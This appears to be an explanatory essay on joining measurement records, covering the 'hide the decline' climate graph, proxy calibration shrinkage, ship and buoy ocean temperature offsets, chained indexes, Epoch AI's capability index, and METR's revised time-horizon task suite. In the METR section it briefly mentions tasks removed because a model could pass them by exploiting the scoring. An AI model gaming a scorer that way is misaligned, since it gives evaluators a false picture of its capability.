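An analyst who pads rather than splices discards the added values after smoothing, so the curve still ends with the proxy's last year. With a centred 50-year average, though, about half the weight in that last year falls on thermometer readings, so the curve bends towards them even if the proxy does not.

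According to its legend, the cover of the WMO (2000) statement shows three reconstructions, by Jones and colleagues, Mann and colleagues, and Briffa, as "50-year smoothed differences" from the 1961–1990 average. In an e-mail of 16 November 1999, which the staff of a US House of Representatives Select Committee later reproduced, Phil Jones of CRU wrote that he had added "the real temps" to the Jones and Mann series from 1981 and to Briffa's from 1961, "to hide the decline". The decline was in tree-ring density, not in measured temperatures. He added annual land and sea temperatures to Mann's series, and April–September land temperatures from north of 20°N to the other two. The 1999 value for Mann's series was an estimate, because the year wasn't over.

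The e-mail implies that Jones smoothed the series after joining them. If he did, a window reaching 25 years in each direction would have mixed thermometer readings into the Briffa curve from about 1936, a quarter of a century before they replaced the proxy data entirely. The caption inside the cover lists "long instrumental records" among the sources but doesn't indicate where they replace the proxy data.

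In November 2009, Jones said he had shown the tree-ring series only up to 1960. Climate Audit's *A good way to deal with a problem* (2009), a post on a blog critical of the CRU reconstructions, objected that the curve labelled "Briffa" plainly continues into the 1990s. Both descriptions are accurate, because the curve continues after the tree-ring values stop. RealClimate (2009), a blog run by climate scientists, replied that Briffa's group had described the decline in *Nature* in 1998 and advised against using the data after 1960. This answers the charge that CRU concealed the decline from other scientists, but not the charge that the cover concealed it from readers.

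The university commissioned an inquiry under Sir Muir Russell. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) found that "the figure supplied for the WMO Report was misleading", given its "subsequent iconic significance". They objected that it did not disclose that one series was "truncated post 1960" or make clear that "proxy and instrumental data were spliced together". They did not find it misleading "to curtail reconstructions at some point per se, or to splice data", but said both procedures "should have been made plain", ideally in the figure and certainly in the caption or text. They added that the reason for curtailing a series should also have been described.

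Russell and colleagues found that the CRU scientists' "rigour and honesty as scientists are not in doubt", but they also found a consistent pattern of insufficient openness. They offered no opinion on whether the science was correct. *Climategate Inquiries*, Montford's report on this and two other inquiries, criticised them as hurried and their panels as insufficiently balanced. RealClimate (2010) objected from the opposite side that the figure could not be called an icon, since hardly anyone had heard of it before the e-mails appeared. None of this changes the figure's two faults. The inquiry dealt with disclosure, but even a fully labelled splice can distort the comparison between past and present.

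### How calibration shrinks the past

A regression on a noisy proxy produces estimates that vary less than the real temperatures. Suppose that a proxy responds to temperature as P = αT + noise, with both quantities measured from their calibration means. Let ρ be the correlation between P and T, and let σ_T and σ_P be their standard deviations. The regression estimate is

T̂ = ρ(σ_T/σ_P)P, so that Var(T̂) = ρ²Var(T)

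Real proxies typically have correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 with the quantity being estimated, so the estimates keep only 16% to 49% of its variance. Regression minimises the squared error, and when the proxy is mostly noise, an estimate near the mean usually has the smallest error.

The reconstruction understates slow changes more than year-to-year ones. Because α equals ρσ_P/σ_T, a true departure of T produces an average estimate of ρ²T. Noise in the proxy makes up some of the lost variation in a single year, but it largely averages out over a century, while the shrinkage remains. Suppose that a medieval century and a recent one were both 0.5 °C warmer than the calibration mean. With a correlation of 0.7, the proxy would put the medieval century at about 0.25 °C above the mean on average, while thermometers would correctly put the recent one at 0.5 °C. A spliced curve would show the recent century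 as about twice as far above the mean as the medieval one, even though both were equally warm.

The analyst can instead rescale the proxy so that its variance matches that of the thermometer readings. The average estimate is then ρT, or 0.35 °C in the example. This loses less of the real change but magnifies the noise, so the record contains more false peaks and dips.

Von Storch and colleagues first tested how much this matters in 2004, using a climate model in which they knew the true temperature everywhere. They took a simulation of the last thousand years and added random noise to the simulated temperatures at the places where Mann's proxies came from. They then tried to recover the hemisphere's average temperature from these artificial proxies. When noise made up half the variance of each proxy, the result kept about 20% of the variance of century-long changes. The formula for a single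 proxy gives 25%, because a ρ² of 0.5 halves the size of slow changes and so quarters their variance. Von Storch and colleagues suggested that real temperatures might have varied at least twice as much as the reconstructions implied.

Wahl, Ritson and Ammann replied that the 2004 study did not test Mann's method, because it removed the trend from the data before calibrating and Mann's group had not. The warming of the 20th century accounts for much of what proxies and temperatures have in common, so removing it weakens the relation and increases the shrinkage. The artificial reconstructions also didn't match the temperatures of the calibration period, so a researcher working with real data would have rejected them. Wahl and colleagues note that when members of von Storch's group repeated the exercise with noise-free proxies and the trend left in, the loss was at most about 0.2 °C, in a simulation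 whose temperatures ranged over 1.3 °C.

In their response, von Storch and colleagues accepted the point about the trend and reran the test with the trend left in, using two climate models, 100 sets of random noise and a noise share of 75%. In the model they had used before, the shrinkage was smaller than in the detrended version but still considerable, and it grew when they made the noise persist from year to year. They also defended removing trends, because if trees grew faster in the 20th century for some reason other than warming, a calibration that includes the trend will count that growth as a response to temperature. The usual check, the RE score, would not have caught the worst cases. Their detrended reconstructions in the earlier model scored 0.26 to 0.61, while Mann's reconstruction scored 0.53 with the proxies available back to 1600.

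The size of the loss therefore depends on the method and on how noisy the proxies are. The main simulation was also imperfect, because it began from modern conditions and drifted for a long time in a way that the real climate probably did not. Climate Audit's *Variability* (2005) accepts the algebra for a simple regression but objects that von Storch's group had not connected it to methods that use many proxies at once. Bürger and Cubasch (2005), in *Are multiproxy climate reconstructions robust?*, were more critical of those methods and doubted that they could be made robust without an estimate of the model's own error. The corrected tests still show a bias in the same direction, which makes recent measurements stand out when they are spliced onto a proxy record.

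### For and against joining the records

The best argument for a splice is that it uses the better instrument wherever one exists. Thousands of thermometers recorded the temperature of 1998, so a climate scientist would not estimate it from tree rings. Calibration has put the proxies on the thermometer scale, so the two records share a unit and a reference period. Without the splice, a graph that ended in 1960 or 1980 would also leave out the warming that readers most want to compare with the past.

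But a shared unit doesn't give the records the same errors or sensitivity. Two comparisons from D'Arrigo's review show how much changing the instrument can affect a slope. For 1970–1992, thermometers show warming 1.4 times as steep as the better tree-ring reconstructions do (0.28 against 0.20 °C per decade). For 1970–2000, they show warming 1.8 times as steep as Wilson's divergence-free reconstruction does (0.32 against 0.18). The thermometers are almost certainly more accurate, but there are no thermometer readings for the 12th century. If trees understated a medieval warming by as much, splicing the records would not correct the error.

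A splice also removes evidence about the proxy's reliability. Only the years after the cut let readers compare the proxy with thermometers at recent temperatures. If the two disagree in those years, readers have reason to doubt the proxy's estimates for other warm periods. Replacing those years with thermometer data makes the record look most reliable where the proxy did worst. Cutting the proxy record short without adding thermometer data hides the same evidence, but readers can at least see that the curve stops and ask why.

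Most researchers have preferred the overlay. CRU said it usually cut the density series in 1960 and overlaid the thermometer data separately, in a submission to the Russell inquiry quoted in Climate Audit's *New Light on “Hide the Decline”* (2011). Russell and colleagues found nothing misleading in the corresponding graph in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. It showed all the relevant published reconstructions they knew of, with their uncertainty, and the text discussed divergence. The IPCC's 2021 assessment also keeps the records separate. In the opening graph of its summary for policymakers, a grey line shows a reconstruction of the years 1–2000 by PAGES 2k, an international group of palaeoclimate researchers, and a black line shows direct observations from 1850 to 2020. Both lines use ten-year averages and the same 1850–1900 baseline, and shading shows the reconstruction's uncertainty.

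Readers can see from separate lines how well the records agree in the years they share, but comparisons across the join still aren't safe. For the 1999 claim about the warmest decade, a fairer comparison would estimate what the proxies would have shown for the 1990s. If Mann's proxies had shrunk that decade as the regression formula implies, with 39% of the variance explained, its +0.45 °C would on average have come out as +0.18 °C. That is still above the +0.11 °C for 1166–1175, but the lead falls from 0.34 °C to 0.07 °C. The shrinkage was probably milder than this because Mann's method preserved the variance of the calibration years, but the size of the lead still depends heavily on the change of instrument.

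A splice is defensible if the two instruments agree throughout a long overlap, including its final years and some years that the analyst kept out of the calibration. The overlap should also reach the levels that the conclusion is about, since a proxy that works in cool decades may fail in hot ones. The analyst needs to smooth the records separately, or stop the smoothed proxy curve before thermometer readings enter the smoothing window. The proxy's error margin should allow for both shrinkage and the uncertain offset between the instruments. The graph should mark the join and any cut, with the reason for the cut. Any claim that the present exceeds the past should also hold within the proxy record alone. The Briffa curve on the WMO cover could not have passed this test, because its recent tree-ring values were falling while temperatures rose.

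## How are two versions of a measure linked, and what error can the link leave?

To join two versions of a measure, an analyst has to estimate the offset between them, and any error in that estimate stays in the joined series. The most direct method is to run the same cases on both versions, take the mean of the differences and shift one series by that amount. For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as a time horizon, it is better to take differences between logarithms, because a harder or easier test is more likely to multiply the results by some factor than to add the same number of minutes to each.

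Suppose that four models have taken both an old and a new version of a time-horizon test:

| Model | Horizon on the old version | Horizon on the new version | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 min | 11 min | 0.1 |
| B | 20 min | 25 min | 0.3 |
| C | 40 min | 57 min | 0.5 |
| D | 80 min | 130 min | 0.7 |

The mean difference is 0.4 doublings, so the analyst multiplies every old horizon by 2^0.4, or 1.32, to put it on the new scale. The standard error of the mean difference is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of models in the overlap. Here s is 0.26 and n is 4, which gives a standard error of 0.13 doublings.

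Testing more models on the new version alone would not reduce this error, because their results contain no information about the old version. The error also does not average out along the series, because it shifts every point on one side of the join by the same amount.

### How a link error changes the slope

Take a series of evenly spaced points over a period T, and suppose that the last fraction f of them are too high by δ. The points after the join are on average T/2 later than the points before it, so the covariance between the error and the date is f(1 − f)δT/2. The variance of the dates is T²/12. A least-squares slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so the slope is off by

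6f(1 − f)δ/T

For example, suppose a quantity really doubles every six months and the join is in the middle of the window (f = 0.5). After the join, the series is half a doubling, or about 41%, too high.

| Length of window | Error in the slope | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 0.125 doublings a year | 5.6 months |
| Two years | 0.375 doublings a year | 5.1 months |
| One year | 0.75 doublings a year | 4.4 months |

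An error that would barely change a six-year trend makes progress over the last year look more than a third faster than it was. An error in the other direction makes progress look slower. If the new values were half a doubling too low, the two-year window would give a doubling time of 7.4 months.

A window that starts after the join has no link error, but it has fewer points. The link error distorts the trend most when the window is one and a half times as long as the time since the join. With a year-old join and the same half-doubling error, a fit to the last 18 months would give a doubling time of 4.9 months instead of 6. Shortening the window to focus on recent progress can therefore increase the distortion, unless the window starts after the join.

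### From ships to buoys

Sea temperature records show how a small offset between instruments can distort a trend over a short period. For most of the 20th century, ships supplied nearly all the readings, using buckets or sensors at the engine's cooling-water intake. Buoys, which read slightly cooler than ships, have since supplied a growing share, and this lowered the average even where the water had not cooled. If buoys read 0.12 °C lower and their share of the average grows by 30 percentage points in a decade, the false cooling is 0.036 °C per decade.

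Karl, Arguez and colleagues (2015), in *Possible artifacts of data biases in the recent global surface warming hiatus*, revised the global surface temperature record kept by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). They compared readings that ships and buoys had taken at about the same place and time, found a mean difference of 0.12 °C, and added it to all the buoy readings. This and other corrections raised the estimated warming trend for 1998–2012, a period many people had called a "hiatus" in warming, from 0.039 to 0.086 °C per decade. For 2000–2014, they found a trend of 0.116 °C per decade, about the same as the 0.113 for 1950–1999.

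The buoy offset became the best-known part of the revision, but it explains less than a quarter of the change in the recent sea-surface trend. From 2000 to 2014, the sea surface warmed 0.064 °C per decade faster in the new record than in the old one. Karl and colleagues attributed 0.030 °C of this difference to continuing a correction for the ships' own biases into recent decades, 0.014 °C to the buoy offset, and 0.012 °C to giving the more accurate buoys more weight.

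US CLIVAR's *The recent global surface warming hiatus* notes that the new analysis also had two more years of data than the IPCC had used. Moving the end of the window from 2012 to 2014 raised the trend since 1998 from 0.086 to 0.106 °C per decade, a little under half the increase from the corrections.

Raising the buoy readings by 0.12 °C gives the same trend as lowering the ship readings by that amount, because the differences between years are the same. The complaint by some critics that NOAA had adjusted good instruments to match bad ones therefore has no bearing on the trend. Temperatures in the bulk of the atmosphere are a poor test of the offset between ships and buoys, because they are measured well above the surface, where air need not warm at the same rate. *Has NOAA 'busted' the pause in global warming?*, a 2015 post on Judith Curry's climate blog, includes the objection that the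 revised trend was an outlier compared with those temperatures.

A better test uses records that need no link. In *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records*, Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2017) built separate records from buoys, satellites and Argo floats, which drift through the ocean and measure its temperature. NOAA's revision had raised the sea-surface trend over the preceding 19 years from 0.07 to 0.12 °C per decade. The single-instrument records generally agreed with the higher figure and showed a large cooling bias in NOAA's older version.

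This strongly supports the corrected recent trend, although the buoy record is not fully independent because NOAA also uses buoys. It is weaker evidence on whether warming had slowed compared with 1950–1999, because that comparison still depends on the earlier ship data.

### Chains of links

Some measures change so often that analysts have to join many versions in a row. The standard example is the consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. People's purchases change, so the basket has to be updated. A chained index measures the price change between two neighbouring periods with one basket, the next change with a newer basket, and so on, then multiplies the results.

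This keeps the basket up to date, but the index can drift. Suppose coffee and tea both cost $1 a packet and a household buys 10 packets of each. The next week, coffee falls to $0.50, and the household buys 20 packets of coffee and 10 of tea. In the third week, prices and purchases return to where they started.

The first week's basket cost $20 and would cost $15 in the second week, so the first link is 0.75. The second week's basket cost $20 and would cost $30 in the third week, so the second link is 1.5. Multiplying the links gives 1.125, a price rise of 12.5%, although every price has returned to its starting level. A direct comparison of the first and third weeks would correctly show no change. The error comes from the changing weights and would occur even if statisticians recorded every price perfectly.

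Measurement errors also build up along a chain. If the errors in the links are independent and each has a standard error of s, a chain of k links has a standard error of s√k. If every link is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the total error is k times the error in one link.

AI indexes can go through versions quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, changed its index twice in about a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported these scores for two leading models:

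| Model | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 55 | 53 |

The updates added new tests, removed one that had become too easy and gave more weight to private questions. Between v4.1.1 and v4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 13 points and GPT-6 Astra lost eight, so no single offset links the two versions. An older model with a score of 50 on v4.1.1 and no later score would get an estimated v4.3 score of 37 if the analyst linked the versions through Fable, and 42 through Astra. Fable and Astra tie for first on v4.3, and this five-point difference is as large as their lead over Muse Spark 1.3, with two other models in between.

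### Linking through shared questions

This year's students never sat last year's exam, so exam boards can link the two exams by including some of the same questions in both. If this year's students do better on the shared questions, they are probably stronger, and any difference in overall marks that their strength doesn't explain probably comes from a difference in the exams' difficulty.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. Analysing two exams separately produces two scales with different zero points. If the exams share some questions, the mean difference in those questions' estimated difficulty gives the shift that aligns the scales.

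This method's weakness is that it assumes the shared questions have stayed equally difficult. If one of ten shared questions leaks and therefore looks one unit easier, the mean difference changes by 0.1 units. The ability estimates for everyone in the later group are then 0.1 units too high, even for students who never saw the leaked question. AI benchmarks have a similar risk because their questions can end up in training data.

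### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

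Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and that one model scores 90% on the older and 20% on the newer. Inverting σ puts the model 2.2 units above the older benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 units below the newer one's, so the newer benchmark is 3.6 units harder. An old model that scores 40% on the older benchmark can then be compared with a recent model that scores 70% on the newer one, even though the two models have no benchmark in common. The recent model is 4.8 units higher.

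The link is weaker when the shared model scores near 0% or 100%. If the shared model had scored 95% instead of 90% on the older benchmark, the gap between the old and recent models would have been 5.6 units instead of 4.8. A change from 50% to 55% would have changed the gap by only 0.2 units. A real fit combines many links, so no single score matters this much.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and left out models scored on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit uses no release dates, so it doesn't assume that progress is steady. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande.

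Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To test how much this estimate depended on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time. The median slope was 0.54, and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of benchmarks alone can move the estimated trend by about a fifth in either direction.

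To check for something like the leaked exam question, they also compared benchmarks from 2024 onwards on which leading AI companies had published results with those on which the companies had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks with published results, equal to about two and a half months of progress. Chance could easily produce a difference this large, but with so few benchmarks the test could have missed a modest bias.

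A single capability number is also a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests geographic location from images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If the models used to link a coding benchmark to a visual one were mostly Claude models, the coding benchmark would look too easy by comparison. As with the Artificial Analysis index, the offset depends partly on which models are used for the link.

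### When few benchmarks separate the newest models

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.21. With these values, a model's expected score rises from 48% at an ECI of 145 to 72% at 150, but only from about 95.5% at 160 to 98.4% at 165. The second rise is small enough for a few faulty questions to hide it.

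A benchmark with a shallower slope covers a wider range but separates nearby models less sharply. WeirdML has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of 0.08, so scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points, compared with 13 for ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range precisely, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range with few questions at each level. Adding questions improves precision in both cases.

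Epoch AI's current model allows for smaller random variation in scores near 0% and 100%. If σ_b is a benchmark's noise at 50%, and μ is the expected score, the standard error in capability from that benchmark alone is roughly

2σ_b / (α_b√(μ(1 − μ)))

when its difficulty and slope are known. At 98% this error is about 3.6 times as large as at 50%. Very easy benchmarks therefore add little to the estimate for a strong model, however many of them it has taken.

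Most models score near zero on very hard benchmarks, which leaves little evidence about how difficult those benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. With so little evidence, the link at the top of the scale can depend on a few models that have just begun to score well.

Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 show wider uncertainty for recent models:

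| Model | Release | ECI | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 3.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 5.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 6.4 points |

Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an interval of 6.4 points covers about five and a half months of progress. The widening comes partly from a shortage of hard benchmarks and partly from how the scale is fixed. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by definition, so those two have no interval, and a model that performs much like GPT-5 will tend to have a narrow one.

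In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The index now includes an AI model only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 10% and 90%. This avoids scoring a model on near-perfect results alone, but it could delay a very strong model's score until enough hard benchmarks are available.

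### Why old scores move

The past values of a chained index usually stay fixed. The ECI re-estimates all model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. For example, a new model's results may show that a benchmark is easier than earlier data suggested. The estimated scores of all the models tested on that benchmark then change, as do the estimated difficulties of the other benchmarks those models were tested on.

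Because the anchors are fixed, such changes also affect other models' scores. If new data shrink the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5% relative to the other gaps, Epoch AI still assigns that gap 20 points, so every other distance grows by about 5%. A model at 160, ten points above GPT-5, moves to about 160.5, and a trend of 14 points a year becomes 14.7. The ratio between two slopes stays the same, which is one reason Epoch AI advises comparing slopes with each other rather than interpreting their absolute size.

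In June 2026, ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's scores as 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, those scores were 162.5 and 161.7. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150. Using the same release dates, growth from GPT-5 to Fable 5 was about 13 points a year in the June edition and about 15 in the September edition.

Mixing scores from different editions would be worse. The June score for GPT-5.5 Pro and the September score for Fable 5 differ by 2.5 points, but the two models' September scores differ by only 0.8 points. Analysts estimating a trend should take all the scores from one edition and keep a copy of that edition so that others can check the calculation after the next update.

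### Putting the version into the trend model

When the original scores are available but re-testing every model is too expensive, an analyst can estimate the trend and the offset together:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date) + c × (version)

The version is 0 for results from the old test and 1 for results from the new one. The coefficient c is the offset between the two versions in doublings, and b is the trend after allowing for that offset. METR's joined trend since 2019 leaves c out, which assumes that the offset is zero.

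If no model has taken both versions, the regression can't separate a change of test from a real jump in capability at the same date, so the offset c includes both. The slope also becomes less certain, because it is estimated only from the changes within each version. With evenly spaced points and the same noise throughout, its standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 3f(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of points before the join, so a join in the middle of the window doubles it.

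Models with results from both versions help a great deal in estimating c, provided the regression treats each pair of results as coming from the same model. The difference within each pair is a direct estimate of c. The interval for the trend should include any remaining uncertainty in c. If c is estimated only from an overlap and has a standard error of 0.13 doublings, a join in the middle of a two-year window adds a standard error of about 0.1 doublings a year to the trend. For a true doubling time of six months, two standard errors either way cover roughly 5.5 to 6.6 months, before counting any other noise.

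A constant version term fails when the offset between versions changes with capability, as it does for the four models in the first table. Their offsets rise from 0.1 to 0.7 doublings, or by 0.2 for each doubling of the old horizon. If the pattern continued, a model with an old horizon of 640 minutes would gain 1.3 doublings on the new version. Correcting by the average shift of 0.4 would leave an error of 0.9 doublings, almost twice the error in the earlier slope example.

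The new version also stretches the scale, so growth of two doublings a year on the old test becomes 2.4 on the new one. The doubling time falls from six months to five, though the models are improving at the same rate as before. Giving each version its own slope would fit the data better, but it could not show whether the scale had stretched or progress had accelerated, because the two would look the same if they began together. To tell them apart, the analyst needs models tested on both versions, including some as capable as those behind the newest results. Plotting the difference between each model's two scores against its score on one version would then show whether a single offset is enough to link them.

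## What did METR's changes of task suite do to its doubling times?

When METR replaced its first time-horizon suite (TH1) with a revised one (TH1.1) in January 2026, the horizons of the seven models with values listed for both versions fell by only about 4% on average. But the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions from 2023 fell by about half, while those of the five models from 2025 rose by nearly a quarter. As a result, progress between 2023 and 2025 looks faster on the new suite than on the old one.

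### The original suite already joined different tests

For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues took 97 longer tasks from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and seven research problems from RE-Bench. They also wrote 66 very short questions, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), to measure models from before 2023.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 predate the harnesses that let a model run commands and work through a long task. They can attempt SWAA because each question takes a single step, such as choosing an option or completing code. The prompt includes a few solved examples to show the expected kind of answer. These models' horizons therefore depend mainly on how often they get very short questions right, while recent models' horizons depend on long tasks with tools.

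Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA questions before seeing any AI model attempt them, and developed the prompt on a separate set of questions, so they couldn't have picked questions to make the early models fit a convenient trend line.

METR places the short questions and the long tasks on one scale, the time humans take to complete them. Its curve treats every doubling of that time as the same increase in difficulty for AI, whether from five seconds to ten or from four hours to eight.

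Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. The new analysis converted human time into difficulty for AI with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also better predicted results left out of the fit.

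The flat stretch affects how fast progress in 2024 looks. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new suite in May 2024, and METR's chart puts o1 at about 40 minutes in December. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. Both increases are about eightfold, or three doublings, but the first took seven months and the second nearly twelve. Most of the first increase was across the flat stretch, so at least part of the difference in speed may come from the scale.

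Linking two task suites also requires timing the same kind of people in both. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. Mixing maintainers' and contractors' times in one suite could therefore introduce an offset of two to four doublings.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and added 73, which brought the total to 228. It also altered 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 a new estimate of human time, and 13 both. The other 102 original tasks were unchanged and make up less than half of the new suite. Most of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring. The added tasks were all HCAST tasks that were not in the original paper but later passed METR's quality checks.

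| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models with an estimate | 33 | 14 |
| Models that set a new high | 17 | 11 |

The added long tasks narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. But the share of long tasks with measured human times fell from 43% to 16%, and the interval narrowed partly because METR treats its estimated task lengths as exact.

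METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend much, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the harness. The table shows the resulting doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with TH1 values for the three early models |
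| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, so the growth rate rose by about a quarter, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. The new doubling time is barely inside the old interval. But that interval also allows for a completely different set of tasks, and the two suites share many of theirs. As METR acknowledges, this makes the interval a poor guide to how far the estimate should move, and the change is larger than the interval makes it look.

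### Why only the recent trends moved

The changes for individual models show where the extra growth came from.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +0.23 |
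| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +0.15 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 877 days later. On TH1, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes, or 4.68 doublings, which gives 188 days per doubling. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or 5.93 doublings, which gives 148 days. The fall in GPT-4's horizon and the rise in GPT-5's contributed equally to the change, since either alone would have given 165 days.

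The gap is wider still when measured from the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On TH1, that version scored well above the March one, and the doubling time from it to GPT-5 was 159 days. On TH1.1, the two GPT-4 versions are almost level, and growth from November to GPT-5 is steeper, with a doubling time of 109 days.

GPT-4o has the same effect on the trend since 2024, because it came out near the start of that window. Its horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old suite and software to about 5 on the new ones. That change shortens the doubling time between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 from 113 days to 93, close to the drop in METR's estimate from 109 to 89.

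Within 2025, the two suites give almost the same doubling time. A line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives 124 days per doubling on TH1 and 120 on TH1.1. Some of this agreement is luck, since there are only four models and the gap is much larger without Opus 4.5. But these models provide little evidence that the new suite revealed faster progress during 2025. Most of the extra growth on TH1.1 is between the GPT-4 generation and the models of early 2025.

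The flat stretch that Fithian found may help explain why the older models' horizons moved so much. Those horizons were between three and ten minutes, a range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. METR's curve has a single steepness for each model, so the fit is a compromise between the flat stretch and the steeper parts on either side. The point where the curve crosses 50% then depends on how many tasks of each length the suite contains, so new tasks can shift the horizon a long way even if the model performs as before.

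The long trend stayed the same because of when the remeasured models were released, since values near the average date hardly affect the slope. For the six models in the table other than Claude Opus 4, which was already behind o3 at its release, the average release date is late October 2024, and both GPT-4 versions came out much earlier. Lowering the GPT-4 values and raising those of the 2025 models both steepen the line through these six, by a total of 0.54 doublings a year.

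Adding GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moves the average date back to about the end of May 2023, between the two GPT-4 versions. The March version now has little effect, and the large fall in the November version's value slightly flattens the line. The dates are also spread much more widely, so the higher 2025 values have less effect. The same revisions now add only 0.05 doublings a year, which shortens a doubling time of 196 days to about 191. METR's fit includes more models, and its doubling time moved by less than a day.

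METR also notes that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well. The early values stayed fixed while GPT-4's fell and those for 2025 models rose, which bends the series upwards. Growth from GPT-3.5, at about 30 seconds, to GPT-4 shrinks from 3.4 doublings to 2.8, and later growth increases. Because the bend falls where the old values meet the new ones, it is only weak evidence that progress sped up after GPT-4.

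If the three early models would also have lost about half their horizons on the new suite, the doubling time since 2019 would be roughly 180 days instead of 196. But they probably would not have lost that much, because the added tasks all come from HCAST and take about a minute or more, while the early horizons depend on questions that take seconds. Keeping the old values is therefore reasonable.

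### New tasks or new software?

METR moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of the move, METR ran three models on both sets of tasks, using both platforms. The last row of the table gives the doubling time implied by the growth from GPT-4o to o3, which was released 338 days after GPT-4o.

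| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
| Doubling time, GPT-4o to o3 | 101 days | 91 days | 79 days | 74 days |

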